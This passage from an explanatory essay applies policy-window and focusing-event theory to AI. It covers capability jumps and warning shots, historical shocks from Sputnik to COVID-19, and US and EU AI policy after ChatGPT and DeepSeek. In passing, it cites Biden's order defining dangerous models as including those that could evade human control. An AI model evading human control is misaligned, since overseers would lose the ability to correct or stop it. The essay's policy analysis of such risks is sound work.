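# AI events that could open windows for action: capability jumps, warning shots, and how to model and prepare for them

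## What a window for action is and what can open one

A window for action, which political scientists call a policy window, is a limited period in which a government, a company or the public can make a decision that was not politically possible before. One opened for US policy on artificial intelligence (AI) in the first half of 2026. In March, the Trump administration's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026) asked Congress to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens. In June, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. It also told them to design a voluntary scheme through which developers can let the government examine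 their strongest models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them.

The reversal was partial. Trump ruled out mandatory licensing in the same order, and the White House denied conducting any oversight of AI models in a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding. Even so, legal commentators writing on Mondaq (2026) called the order a notable departure for this administration. They attributed the change to the arrival of new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), the best known being Anthropic's Claude Mythos. A trigger is an event that opens a window, or that people expect to open one. Most alarming events trigger very little, and political scientists have been trying to explain why for about forty years.

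### Kingdon's three streams

One of the most widely followed explanations comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. He interviewed people who worked on US health and transport policy, and in 1984 he published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, a book about why only some issues rise to the top of the government's agenda.

In the textbook version of policymaking, officials notice a problem, work out a solution and adopt it. Kingdon found something messier. In his framework, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarise, three streams of activity run side by side, each with little regard for the others:

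- Problems: the conditions that compete for officials' attention. Officials learn of them from statistics, from reports on how existing programmes are doing, and from sudden events.
- Proposals (Kingdon's own name for this is the policy stream): the laws, rules and plans that experts, officials and advocates draft and refine, often long before anybody in power wants them.
- Politics: which party governs, what interest groups want, and the "national mood", by which Kingdon meant the public's preferences as elected officials perceive them.

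A window opens when people in power are paying attention to a problem, a workable proposal is at hand, and the politicians who could adopt it have a reason to. The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska is a fairly clear example. Congress had long been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation. After television showed oiled wildlife to the rest of the country, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The spill had given legislators a problem they could not ignore and a reason to settle a familiar argument.

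The Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, draws on Kingdon to list reasons a window may close: the problem may look fixed, the crisis may pass, a key official may leave, or no single proposal may emerge from the competing ones. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone has the chance to use them. Attention tends to move to the next problem before anyone can design an answer to the current one from scratch, so someone has to have drafted the law, rule or plan before the event. Many of the aviation-security ideas that the US government took up after the attacks of September 11, 2001 had already reached the agenda after earlier incidents and stalled.

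Kingdon called the people who keep such proposals ready policy entrepreneurs. They may be elected politicians, civil servants, academics or lobbyists, and they all invest their own time, money and reputation in a cause in the hope of a later return. One of Kingdon's cases was Abe Bergman, a physician who helped to get flammable children's sleepwear regulated. Kingdon wrote that entrepreneurs "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). When a suitable problem comes along, they argue that it calls for their solution. *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* (Cairney, 2017) compares them to surfers waiting for a big wave. The comparison is a useful corrective to heroic accounts of entrepreneurs, because they choose their position and timing but don't create the opportunity.

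*Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes the politics after a disaster as a contest over time. Advocates hurry to link an old idea to the new problem, while opponents try to slow the process until alarm gives way to a discussion of costs. Delay can therefore defeat a proposal even if nobody has argued against it on its merits.

### Events that force attention

Kingdon thought that statistics alone rarely push a problem to the top of the agenda, and that a "focusing event" is often needed. He used the term loosely to cover a crisis or disaster, a symbol that suddenly catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, who has studied the politics of disasters since the 1990s, narrowed it to something researchers could measure. In Birkland's 1997 definition, quoted by DeLeo and colleagues, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It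 does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public also learn of it at virtually the same time. This last condition matters because officials and industry then have no head start, which they might have used to shape the story.

The word "potential" is needed because, as Birkland concedes, the theory works only in hindsight. Researchers can tell how much an event focused attention by watching what followed, for which he suggests a period of two years. An event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but it doesn't guarantee a change in policy. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland 1998), most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents did change which issues dominated their field, but changing what people discuss is much easier than changing what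 they enact. Even a new law may show less change than it seems to. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many post-disaster laws simply send more money to existing institutions and programmes without looking closely at whether those worked.

Two other theories explain why change comes in bursts and why the bursts are short. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in 1993 that most policy areas stay still for long periods because a "policy monopoly" controls how people define the issue and who has access to the institutions that decide it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that policy can change when the monopoly breaks down. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public attention fades. The public discovers a problem with alarm and enthusiasm, realises what progress would cost, and gradually loses interest, often while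 the problem remains.

A later test of Downs's cycle gives some reason to think that even brief attention can have lasting effects. According to *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), organisational activity in the US government peaked during or immediately after the peak in public concern. If officials act that early, what they create can outlast the concern that prompted it, as the oil-spill law of 1990 did.

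### Capability jumps and warning shots

Two kinds of AI event can act as triggers. A capability jump is a new AI system that can do much more than its audience expected, whether or not it has caused harm. A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger and could prompt a response to it.

How people respond depends partly on whether an event shows them power or danger. They may try to restrict AI development, speed it up, or defend themselves against its effects. People who have just seen power may want more of it or fear that a rival will get it first, while people who have just seen danger are more likely to ask for protection, though not necessarily for slower development. One event can show both. A model that finds security holes in software faster than human experts is a product to a company that sells security and a threat to a bank with old computers. Whether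 an event counts as a jump also depends on what the audience expected, so a model that surprised none of its engineers may still surprise legislators.

Birkland's definition fits warning shots better than capability jumps, because a jump need not hurt anyone, it happens in no particular place, and the developer usually knows about it before everyone else. Kingdon's looser definition fits jumps more easily. His example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, a medical imaging machine that came to stand for the rising cost of high-technology medicine, and a striking AI model can play a similar part. So can an official's personal experience of watching a model do something the official had thought was years away. But Kingdon also held that symbols mostly reinforce something already happening and seldom start it, because they catch on by expressing clearly what people already vaguely sense. If the same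 is true of AI, a jump should mainly influence people who were already half-persuaded.

In 2023, Oliver Guest of the research organisation Rethink Priorities defined a "risk awareness moment" as the point from which the relevant audiences are so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures against those risks are possible, though not certain. Such measures include national regulation, unilateral action by a country's security services, and agreements between countries or AI companies. Under his definition, the concern can have any cause, such as an AI system failing badly or a book persuading people, and it can develop in a day or over several years. The relevant audience depends on the measure. A safety agreement between AI companies might require only that their leaders be worried, whereas a national law requires worried people in government and perhaps a worried public too.

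Guest was careful to say that awareness does not ensure action, and gave three reasons:

- Institutions may be unable to put adequate measures in place, particularly at speed.
- People who come to see how dangerous advanced AI could be may see at the same time how beneficial it could be, and decide that the benefits are worth the risk.
- Countries may fail to cooperate even when all of them are alarmed. The United States and China, for instance, might each decline to limit the training of AI models for fear that the other would cheat.

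He also allowed that for some audiences the moment may never come, because AI could advance too fast for public opinion to catch up.

Unlike Kingdon's window, Guest's moment marks a beginning but no end. Downs's cycle is a reason to doubt that concern stays high once it has risen. Guest gave another reason to act quickly. If people are finally alarmed by an AI system powerful enough to cause a serious disaster, systems powerful enough to cause an irreversible one may soon follow.

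### Eight criteria for a warning shot

A more detailed attempt to say which events would work is a 2026 post, "Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk: Will Society Answer?" Its authors want an immediate halt to work that extends the general capabilities of AI, and they ask which events could bring effective action of that kind. An event would have to meet eight criteria:

1. Likely: it is plausible, on present knowledge, that the event will happen at all.
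2. Timely: it comes while a preventive response is still possible.
3. Visceral: it makes an impression, and people notice it.
4. Sudden: the event, or its felt impact, falls within a short time, so that society has a shared moment of alarm.
5. Unexpected: it lies well outside what the audience had thought plausible. Otherwise people can write it off as a fluke.
6. Attributed to AI: people believe that AI caused or enabled it. For this purpose it is not critical that they are right.
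7. Producing backlash: it makes people hostile to further AI development instead of enthusiastic about it.
8. Met by an available response: a well-formed and legitimate policy already exists, with advocates in a position to push it. It also helps if governments have already tried the easier measures and seen them fail.

Much of this list restates Kingdon and Birkland. The visceral, sudden and unexpected event is close to a focusing event, and the available response is a ready-made proposal backed by a policy entrepreneur. The grading of particular events leaves out the eighth criterion, since it depends mostly on what people have prepared and little on the event itself. The sixth and seventh criteria are new. An AI system's part in a disaster may be very hard to establish, whereas there is little doubt about oil's part in an oil spill. Even when everyone agrees on the AI system's part, they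 may conclude that they need better AI.

Anyone who requires an event to meet all eight criteria on the list should expect most candidates to fail. If an event had a 70 per cent chance of meeting each criterion, and the chances were independent, it would meet all eight about 6 per cent of the time (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058). The true figure would be higher, because the chances surely aren't independent. Sudden events, for example, also tend to be visceral and surprising.

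Research on disasters also complicates the case for suddenness and surprise. DeLeo and colleagues agree that both make an event more influential, but claiming that nobody could have foreseen the event also lets those responsible blame chance instead of human failure. This is a problem for anyone who wants new rules for the people at fault. They also cite findings that one-off events tend not to open windows, and that windows open as experience of a problem accumulates. The paper that proposes the eight criteria raises nearly the opposite concern, that a series of incidents, each a little worse than the last, will make people less alarmed (normalisation). Both can happen, and a list that grades events one at a time cannot show whether the fifth incident in a series will finally persuade people or be one more that they have got used to.

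The criteria are also specific to whether an event would lead to restraint in AI development, and a window for another purpose may need different ones. Backlash is necessary for a halt, but someone who wants money for network defence doesn't need it, and someone who wants to speed AI up needs the opposite. An agreement among a few company leaders may not require an event that the public finds visceral, or even hears about. Trump's order of June 2026 would count for little under the eight criteria, because much of it concerns hardening computer systems and none of it limits what developers may build. But it was still a window for people who had spent years asking the US government to test frontier models before their release.

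## Shocks before AI: Sputnik, nuclear accidents, COVID-19 and mass shootings

### Sputnik

A capability jump can open a window for action without hurting anyone. On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite. A rocket powerful enough to put it into orbit could also carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States. President Eisenhower publicly played down the launch, but Senator Lyndon Johnson saw an issue that mattered to the country and could help his career and party. He began planning a Senate investigation that night, according to an aide cited in American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*.

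Within eleven months Congress had passed two large laws. The National Aeronautics and Space Act, which Eisenhower signed in July 1958, created NASA. The *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (U.S. Congress, 1958) followed on September 2 and paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. It authorised 1,000 fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. In that first year the government distributed $30.5 million in loan funds to 1,201 colleges and universities, according to the annual report of the National Science Foundation (NSF, 1959), the federal agency that funds basic research.

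Both laws had roots in earlier work. Paul Dembling, the chief lawyer of the existing federal aeronautics agency, was one of the main drafters of the space bill, according to a collection of participants' recollections (NASA, 1998). The Senate had passed education funding bills in each of the three previous Congresses, but all of them had died in the House. In a Senate Historical Office interview, *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible, said they failed partly because the Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed federal money for local schools. He added that opponents could sink almost any bill by bringing up communism, race or religion.

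Soon after the launch, McClure sent the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, a memo arguing that Sputnik was their opportunity to present education as defence. In the House, Carl Elliott was already holding hearings on education when the news broke. A colleague told WHYY's *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* that he wanted to go home at once because "this is our chance to do something."

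The U.S. Senate's *Stewart E. McClure* describes an education bill already under consideration that McClure suggested repackaging. In McClure's own account, the proposal was less ready. Committee staff spent the autumn collecting ideas from scientific societies and language teachers, and had a list by mid-December and a bill by January. Before Sputnik, advocates had mainly demanded school buildings and higher pay for teachers, and the new act was about neither. Their long campaign had given them allies and a knowledge of what the House would reject, but the window opened for a different proposal from the one they had been pushing. The act also required a loyalty oath from professors who took the money, which a Republican staff member suggested just as the committee was finishing the bill and which infuriated universities.

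Sputnik doesn't deserve all the credit for the growth in NSF's budget. Funding rose from $16 million in fiscal 1956 to $39 million in fiscal 1957, which ended three months before the launch. It then reached $50 million in 1958 and $133 million in 1959. The jump before Sputnik was almost as large in percentage terms as the one after it, although the later jump involved far more money. Mazuzan, the agency's historian, writes in *The National Science Foundation* that on research facilities the launch "merely" pushed the government faster along a course the agency had recommended in June 1957. The increase lasted, and funding was about $500 million by 1968.

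None of this slowed rocketry. Americans had seen a rival's power and wanted more of their own. People usually use "Sputnik moment" to mean this kind of reaction, and many applied the term to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek's success in 2025.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

Nuclear accidents pushed policy in the other direction. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a cooling malfunction that mechanical failures and operators' mistakes made worse. Ben Norman recounts the accident in a review of past warning shots for The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and international coordination. The reactor released negligible radiation and killed nobody at the time, but around 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had come out 12 days earlier and added to the alarm.

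The domestic response was very large for an accident that did so little physical harm. A presidential commission's report prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reform operator training and emergency planning. By December 1979 the industry had set up and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspected plants and compared them to put pressure on those that lagged behind. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors, and according to Norman, regulators approved no new commercial reactors until 2012.

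Governments abroad mostly sent observers and reviewed their own plants. In 1982, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-affiliated body, began offering safety reviews to countries that asked for them. No treaty followed, and Norman's explanation is that the harm stayed inside the United States and American regulators could fix the failings themselves.

Chernobyl was different on both counts. On April 26, 1986, a reactor at the plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread fallout as far as Scandinavia and Germany. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected abnormal radiation, and the Soviet Union admitted to an accident only after Sweden demanded an explanation. No treaty obliged it to warn its neighbours. Within five months, countries agreed through the IAEA on two binding conventions, one on early notification of nuclear accidents and one on assistance after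 them.

The IAEA had staff who could draft a treaty, engineers whom both sides in the Cold War trusted, and the Soviet Union as a member. Norman argues that without the agency, governments would probably have spent years building a forum. Even the Mine Ban Treaty, which its supporters rushed through by unusual means, took 14 months. Norman's argument seems right, but the conventions were also quick to negotiate because they required so little of governments. They covered warning and help after an accident, and left each country to decide how to build and run its reactors.

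Three Mile Island eventually influenced nuclear safety internationally. After Chernobyl, nuclear operators around the world formed an association modelled on the institute that the American industry had set up after Three Mile Island, which already had years of practice. An event that fails to open a window for action may therefore still produce something useful for a later one, though a later window may not open. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl but led to a non-binding action plan.

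### COVID-19

COVID-19 killed around seven million people, according to UN Geneva (2025). Scientists developed vaccines remarkably quickly during the emergency, but preparation for the next pandemic has gone much less well. Harm alone doesn't seem to determine how much governments spend on prevention, or the pandemic would have prompted far more spending than any reactor accident.

In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65.3 billion on pandemic preparedness over seven to ten years, starting with $15 billion (Buntz, 2021). The White House compared the effort to the Apollo moon missions. One advocate already feared that without funding the plan would become "a smart unfunded mandate", according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*. The main vehicle for the funding was the Build Back Better Act, a huge domestic spending bill. The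 original version included $51.8 billion for public health and pandemic preparedness, but pressure over cost then cut the whole package from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion, according to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021).

Congress passed pandemic legislation in December 2022, but without major new money for preparedness (Axios, *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews*, 2022). The administration then asked for $20 billion over five years in its 2024 budget request (Healio, *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic*, 2024). By March 2024, much of Congress had moved on, Axios (2024) reported. That month's spending package gave the agency that develops emergency vaccines and treatments another $65 million, and took back $4.3 billion in unspent COVID-19 funds that Republicans called unnecessary. Of Kingdon's three streams, the problem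 was undeniable and a policy proposal existed, but the political support was no longer there.

The international response was slower still. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a body to negotiate a pandemic agreement in December 2021, about two years after the outbreak began. They produced a text in April 2025 after 13 formal rounds of talks, according to IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025). A committee approved it the next month by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions (PAHO, 2025), and the World Health Assembly adopted it on May 20. The United States took no part in the final negotiations (CIDRAP, *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*).

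Think Global Health (2025) describes the agreement's provisions on production as the first in any international agreement to oblige countries to work toward making medical products in more places. Under the agreement's central bargain, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences in return for fair access to the resulting vaccines and treatments.

Countries still haven't agreed on that bargain. The agreement, which Norman calls the first legally binding global treaty on pandemic preparedness, doesn't bind anyone yet. Countries cannot sign it until they have adopted an annex on pathogen sharing, and it then needs 60 ratifications. WHO's *Seventy-ninth World Health Assembly* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the assembly gave negotiators up to another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes disputes over where to keep samples and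 data, when the duty to share benefits should begin, and how much of the contracts with manufacturers to fix in advance. In November the members were still aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (2026) concludes that the world is no safer from pandemics than it was. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects an AI-enabled pandemic to lead to prevention on its own.

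### Five conditions for an international agreement

Norman wanted to know when warning shots lead to agreements between countries. He compared the two nuclear accidents, COVID-19 and earlier epidemics, and the hole in the ozone layer, and found agreements more likely where five conditions already held:

- **Existing institutions:** a body has the expertise and standing to bring governments together and draft a treaty.
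- **Clear attribution:** the evidence about what caused the harm is unambiguous.
- **Harm across borders:** several countries suffer directly and so have a shared stake.
- **Aligned political incentives:** governments have enough reason to cooperate in spite of their rivalries.
- **Ready-made solutions:** a technical or legal response is available for quick use.

The ozone case fits better than the other precedents, including Sputnik, which Norman did not examine. Scientists proposed in 1974 that chemicals called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and for ten years the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation. When researchers discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, the UN's environment programme already had a framework for a treaty, and the manufacturer DuPont had developed profitable substitutes and now supported regulation. Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol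 in 1987.

| Condition | Sputnik | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institutions | Yes, in the US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Origin disputed |
| Harm across borders | No harm | No | Yes | Yes, worldwide |
| Aligned incentives | In the US only | In the US only | Largely | Weak |
| Ready-made solutions | Partly, in the US | For the US only | Yes | Partly |
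| Result | Two US laws in 11 months | US reforms, no treaty | Two conventions in 5 months | Agreement after 5 years, not open for signature |

Institutions existed in all four cases, so they can't explain why only Chernobyl led to a quick treaty. But a lack of institutions could still prevent one, and Norman worries about this for AI, where no body combines deep technical expertise with the standing to convene rival powers.

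He also thinks the argument over whether COVID-19 came from animals or a laboratory accident hampered cooperation. It clearly soured relations between the United States and China. But the negotiators working on the annex disagree about who must share what, and agreeing on the virus's origin wouldn't settle that. Harm across borders distinguishes Chernobyl from Three Mile Island, but it didn't ensure cooperation during COVID-19, when richer countries secured vaccines for their own people first.

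Aligned incentives seem to be the most important condition, and they are also the hardest to check in advance. An observer in 1986 could have found out whether DuPont had a substitute to sell, but would have found it much harder to predict that the Soviet government would cooperate after first concealing the disaster. If an analyst infers that incentives were aligned from the fact that countries signed, the reasoning is circular and doesn't explain why they signed.

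Biden's pandemic plan was ready but went mostly unfunded. How much a proposal costs, and who has to pay for it, probably matters at least as much as whether it has already been written. A promise to warn neighbouring countries, by contrast, costs a government very little.

Norman rightly calls his conditions a rough map rather than a predictive model. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so a handful of cases cannot show which conditions matter. He included failures as well as successes, but he chose events that were well documented and often mentioned by people working on AI governance, and shocks that changed nothing seldom meet either criterion.

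This is selection bias, and it can be severe. Suppose 100 similar shocks occur and ten lead to major laws. If historians write about all ten but only five of the other 90, their readers will think that two shocks in three change policy, when the true figure is one in ten.

### Gun laws after mass shootings

The remedy is to select events regardless of what followed them, and to compare places that had one with places that didn't. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin did this for the 50 US states in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019). They counted 169 mass shootings between 1989 and 2014, including only those that killed at least four people besides the attacker and had no connection to gangs, drugs or other crime. At least three of those killed had to be neither related to nor romantically involved with the attacker. They also collected every firearm bill they could identify in state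 legislatures from 1990 to 2014, which came to 20,409 bills and 3,199 laws.

Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a state after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. The expected number of bills or laws, *y*, in state *s* and year *t* is:

E[*y*ₛₜ] = exp(αₛ + λₜ + δₛ*t* + β·Shootₛ,ₜ₋₁ + γ·Xₛₜ)

Here αₛ is the state's usual level of activity, λₜ captures whatever affected all states that year, and δₛ*t* is the state's own trend. X stands for other influences, such as unemployment. Shoot records whether the state had a mass shooting the year before, and β measures the effect of that shooting. The method assumes that without the shooting the state would have changed much as the others did. To test this, the researchers checked that earlier gun legislation didn't predict shootings. They also assigned imaginary shootings to states at random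 1,000 times and found no effect.

A mass shooting increased the number of firearm bills introduced the following year by 15 per cent, or about 2.4 bills in an average state. Each additional death raised the number by a further 2.3 per cent. Mass shootings accounted for only about 0.13 per cent of gun deaths, but by a rough estimate, one death in a mass shooting prompted as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. An extra hour of gun-related coverage on the evening news was associated with 13 per cent more bills, but the deadliest shootings also get the most coverage, so the effects of deaths and coverage are hard to separate.

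The laws that passed changed far less. Across all states, the number of gun laws enacted rose by about 9 per cent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. A clear effect appeared only when the researchers separated laws that loosened gun restrictions from those that tightened them, and grouped states by the party controlling the legislature. Republican-controlled legislatures enacted 115 per cent more laws loosening restrictions. Democratic-controlled legislatures showed no significant change in either kind of law.

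The 1989 schoolyard massacre in Stockton is a poor guide to what usually follows a mass shooting. Scholars have credited it with bringing about California's ban on assault weapons, and someone working from such famous cases could easily have concluded the opposite of what the study found. The study doesn't contradict those scholars, and it did find more laws tightening gun control after shootings that killed ten or more people, though from only 11 observations.

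Legislators who loosened gun laws were also responding to the shootings. After the 2018 attack at a high school in Parkland, Florida, the state allowed teachers to carry guns in schools, and a Republican legislator said that armed "good guys" could stop the bad ones. Organisation probably mattered too. Gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership, and gun-rights supporters were more likely to write letters and give money. Poliquin later told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected gun-control campaigners to have specific policies ready more often in future. If they do, mass shootings could start to have different effects on gun laws.

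The study's analysis of whether laws tightened or loosened gun control uses only 37 per cent of the laws, because the two people who classified each law from a summary often disagreed. Counting laws also gives a minor rule the same weight as a major one. And because the method removes effects common to all states, it misses the national reaction to a shooting like the one at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012.

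Its findings may not carry over well to AI either, since American gun politics is a long-running dispute between organised groups. The method also needs many similar events, and many legislatures unaffected by them to compare. There was only one Sputnik, and most AI events of the past few years reached every government at the same time.

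## ChatGPT in 2022 and DeepSeek in 2025: two surprises, two kinds of response

### ChatGPT and the policies of 2023

The American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. It had over a million users within five days, according to TIME's *The 3 Most Important AI Policy Milestones of 2023* (2023). Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, cite an estimate of 100 million monthly users by January 2023. Much of the technology predated the launch, as OpenAI had offered developers similar language models since 2020. The company presented ChatGPT as a research preview. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rightly says that the chatbot turned AI's potential into something people could try for themselves and argue about. It also calls the launch a carefully staged media event, which probably gives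 OpenAI too much credit for planning.

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of any model more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major company did. In May, the heads of the leading AI companies and hundreds of researchers signed a much shorter statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

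Much of the public explanation of what ChatGPT meant therefore came from researchers and company heads. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers and found that academics led the debate while politicians stayed relatively quiet. It also suggests that the debate became more concerned with risk, though the findings are preliminary and cover only one country. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, recalls that AI companies spent 2023 insisting they were worried about safety and "pro-regulation".

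Governments made their largest decisions within six weeks of each other late that year. On October 30, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which required developers to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. Experts told TIME that he had reached the limits of his powers and that anything more forceful would need a law from Congress, which did not pass one.

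On November 1 and 2, the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration that GZERO Media (2023) called a statement of intent. The UK and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests frontier models. On December 8, European Union negotiators agreed on the AI Act, which included binding rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks.

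### Which proposals already existed

The European rules had the longest history. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT. Its draft regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and barely addressed models that might each have thousands of uses. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who advised the Commission, sent 20 pages of comments on an early draft. He objected that anything missing from its list of high-risk uses would escape the rules, according to an article in the Deccan Herald.

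FLI pointed out the same gap in a public consultation in August 2021. That November, Slovenia, then chairing the council of member governments, suggested that general-purpose models might need separate treatment, and France advanced a proposal for this in 2022. By the end of that year the governments had agreed that companies providing such systems should have some obligations. This history comes from *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026). Uuk works for FLI and helped shape the provisions, which is a reason to be wary of the article's praise for them, but the dates show that the proposal came before ChatGPT.

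ChatGPT made legislators willing to go further in regulating AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a position that set separate rules for the large models that companies build other products on. Opposition grew once the costs became clearer. According to Gstrein and colleagues, France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged the Parliament's position that autumn, and general-purpose AI was among the most disputed subjects in negotiations that ended with a 36-hour session. France had wanted separate treatment for these models a year earlier, but it now had a promising developer of its own, Mistral.

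The compromise requires most providers to document their models, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous weaknesses, protect them against hackers and report serious incidents.

Biden's order also drew on earlier work. It cites the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published eight weeks before ChatGPT, and the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidelines that Congress commissioned in a January 2021 law. The order's definition of a dangerous model was more recent, and covered models that could help non-experts make biological weapons, carry out powerful cyberattacks or evade human control.

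### The window closes

With Congress inactive, American advocates of binding rules turned to California. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that developers would also have had to be able to turn off any model under their direct control. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. OpenAI's opposition came a year after its chief executive had asked the US Senate for regulation.

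The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security", because it covered only large and expensive models and ignored whether anyone was using them in risky settings. He was recommending roughly the approach the European Commission had started with, which left out general-purpose models. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the bill's three sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

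Two months later, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) that safety advocates had attempted more than the window allowed. He points out that laws against future dangers impose costs immediately but don't noticeably improve anyone's life in the near term. Some advocates had also relied on the threat of AI-designed pathogens, and lost credibility when tests suggested that the models of the time posed only a limited biological risk. Meanwhile, the fight over SB 1047 had brought together opponents who would organise faster next time. Leicht would have used the window to build institutions like the safety institutes, whose advice would carry weight when the dangers became more concrete. He concedes that this argument is less persuasive if AI's dangers arrive in a sudden jump, without a large warning shot first.

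President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day in office, as he had promised during his campaign. The order had lasted less than 15 months. The international consensus also weakened in February, when the United States and the UK declined to sign the declaration of a follow-up summit in Paris.

The European rules lasted. They have applied since August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The EU office responsible for them has more than 125 staff, according to Uuk. Both safety institutes also survived, although each government removed "safety" from its institute's name in 2025.

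Executive action can last without legislation, since neither institute began with a law. They probably survived because a government that cares little about catastrophic risk may still want people who can measure what AI models do. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also notes that Trump's order of June 2026 includes some tasks similar to those in the revoked order.

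SB 1047 also led to more than Leicht's account suggests. Exactly a year after vetoing it, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Wiener wrote both bills, and for the second he could narrow the first and draw on Newsom's written explanation of what was wrong with it.

### DeepSeek's cheap model

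On the day Trump revoked the order, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Anyone could download and run it. Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that R1 roughly matched OpenAI's best available reasoning model, o1, in mathematics and science. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), while OpenAI charged $60 for the preview version of o1, about 27 times as much.

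The reported cost of training was even more surprising. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.576 million, while outside estimates for GPT-4 and two other well-known American models ranged from $79 million to $192 million. The comparison overstates DeepSeek's advantage because the company's figure left out earlier research and experiments. GPT-4 had also finished training more than two years earlier, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Still, DW's *DeepSeek's popularity should be a wake-up call, Trump says* (2025) reported that the chatbot appeared to have shattered a widespread belief that developing AI takes many billions of dollars.

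American officials had another reason to be surprised. Since October 2022, the United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China to hold back its AI companies. DeepSeek's models relied on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the limits, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). The government restricted the H800 too in 2023, but Chinese companies had already stocked up on it.

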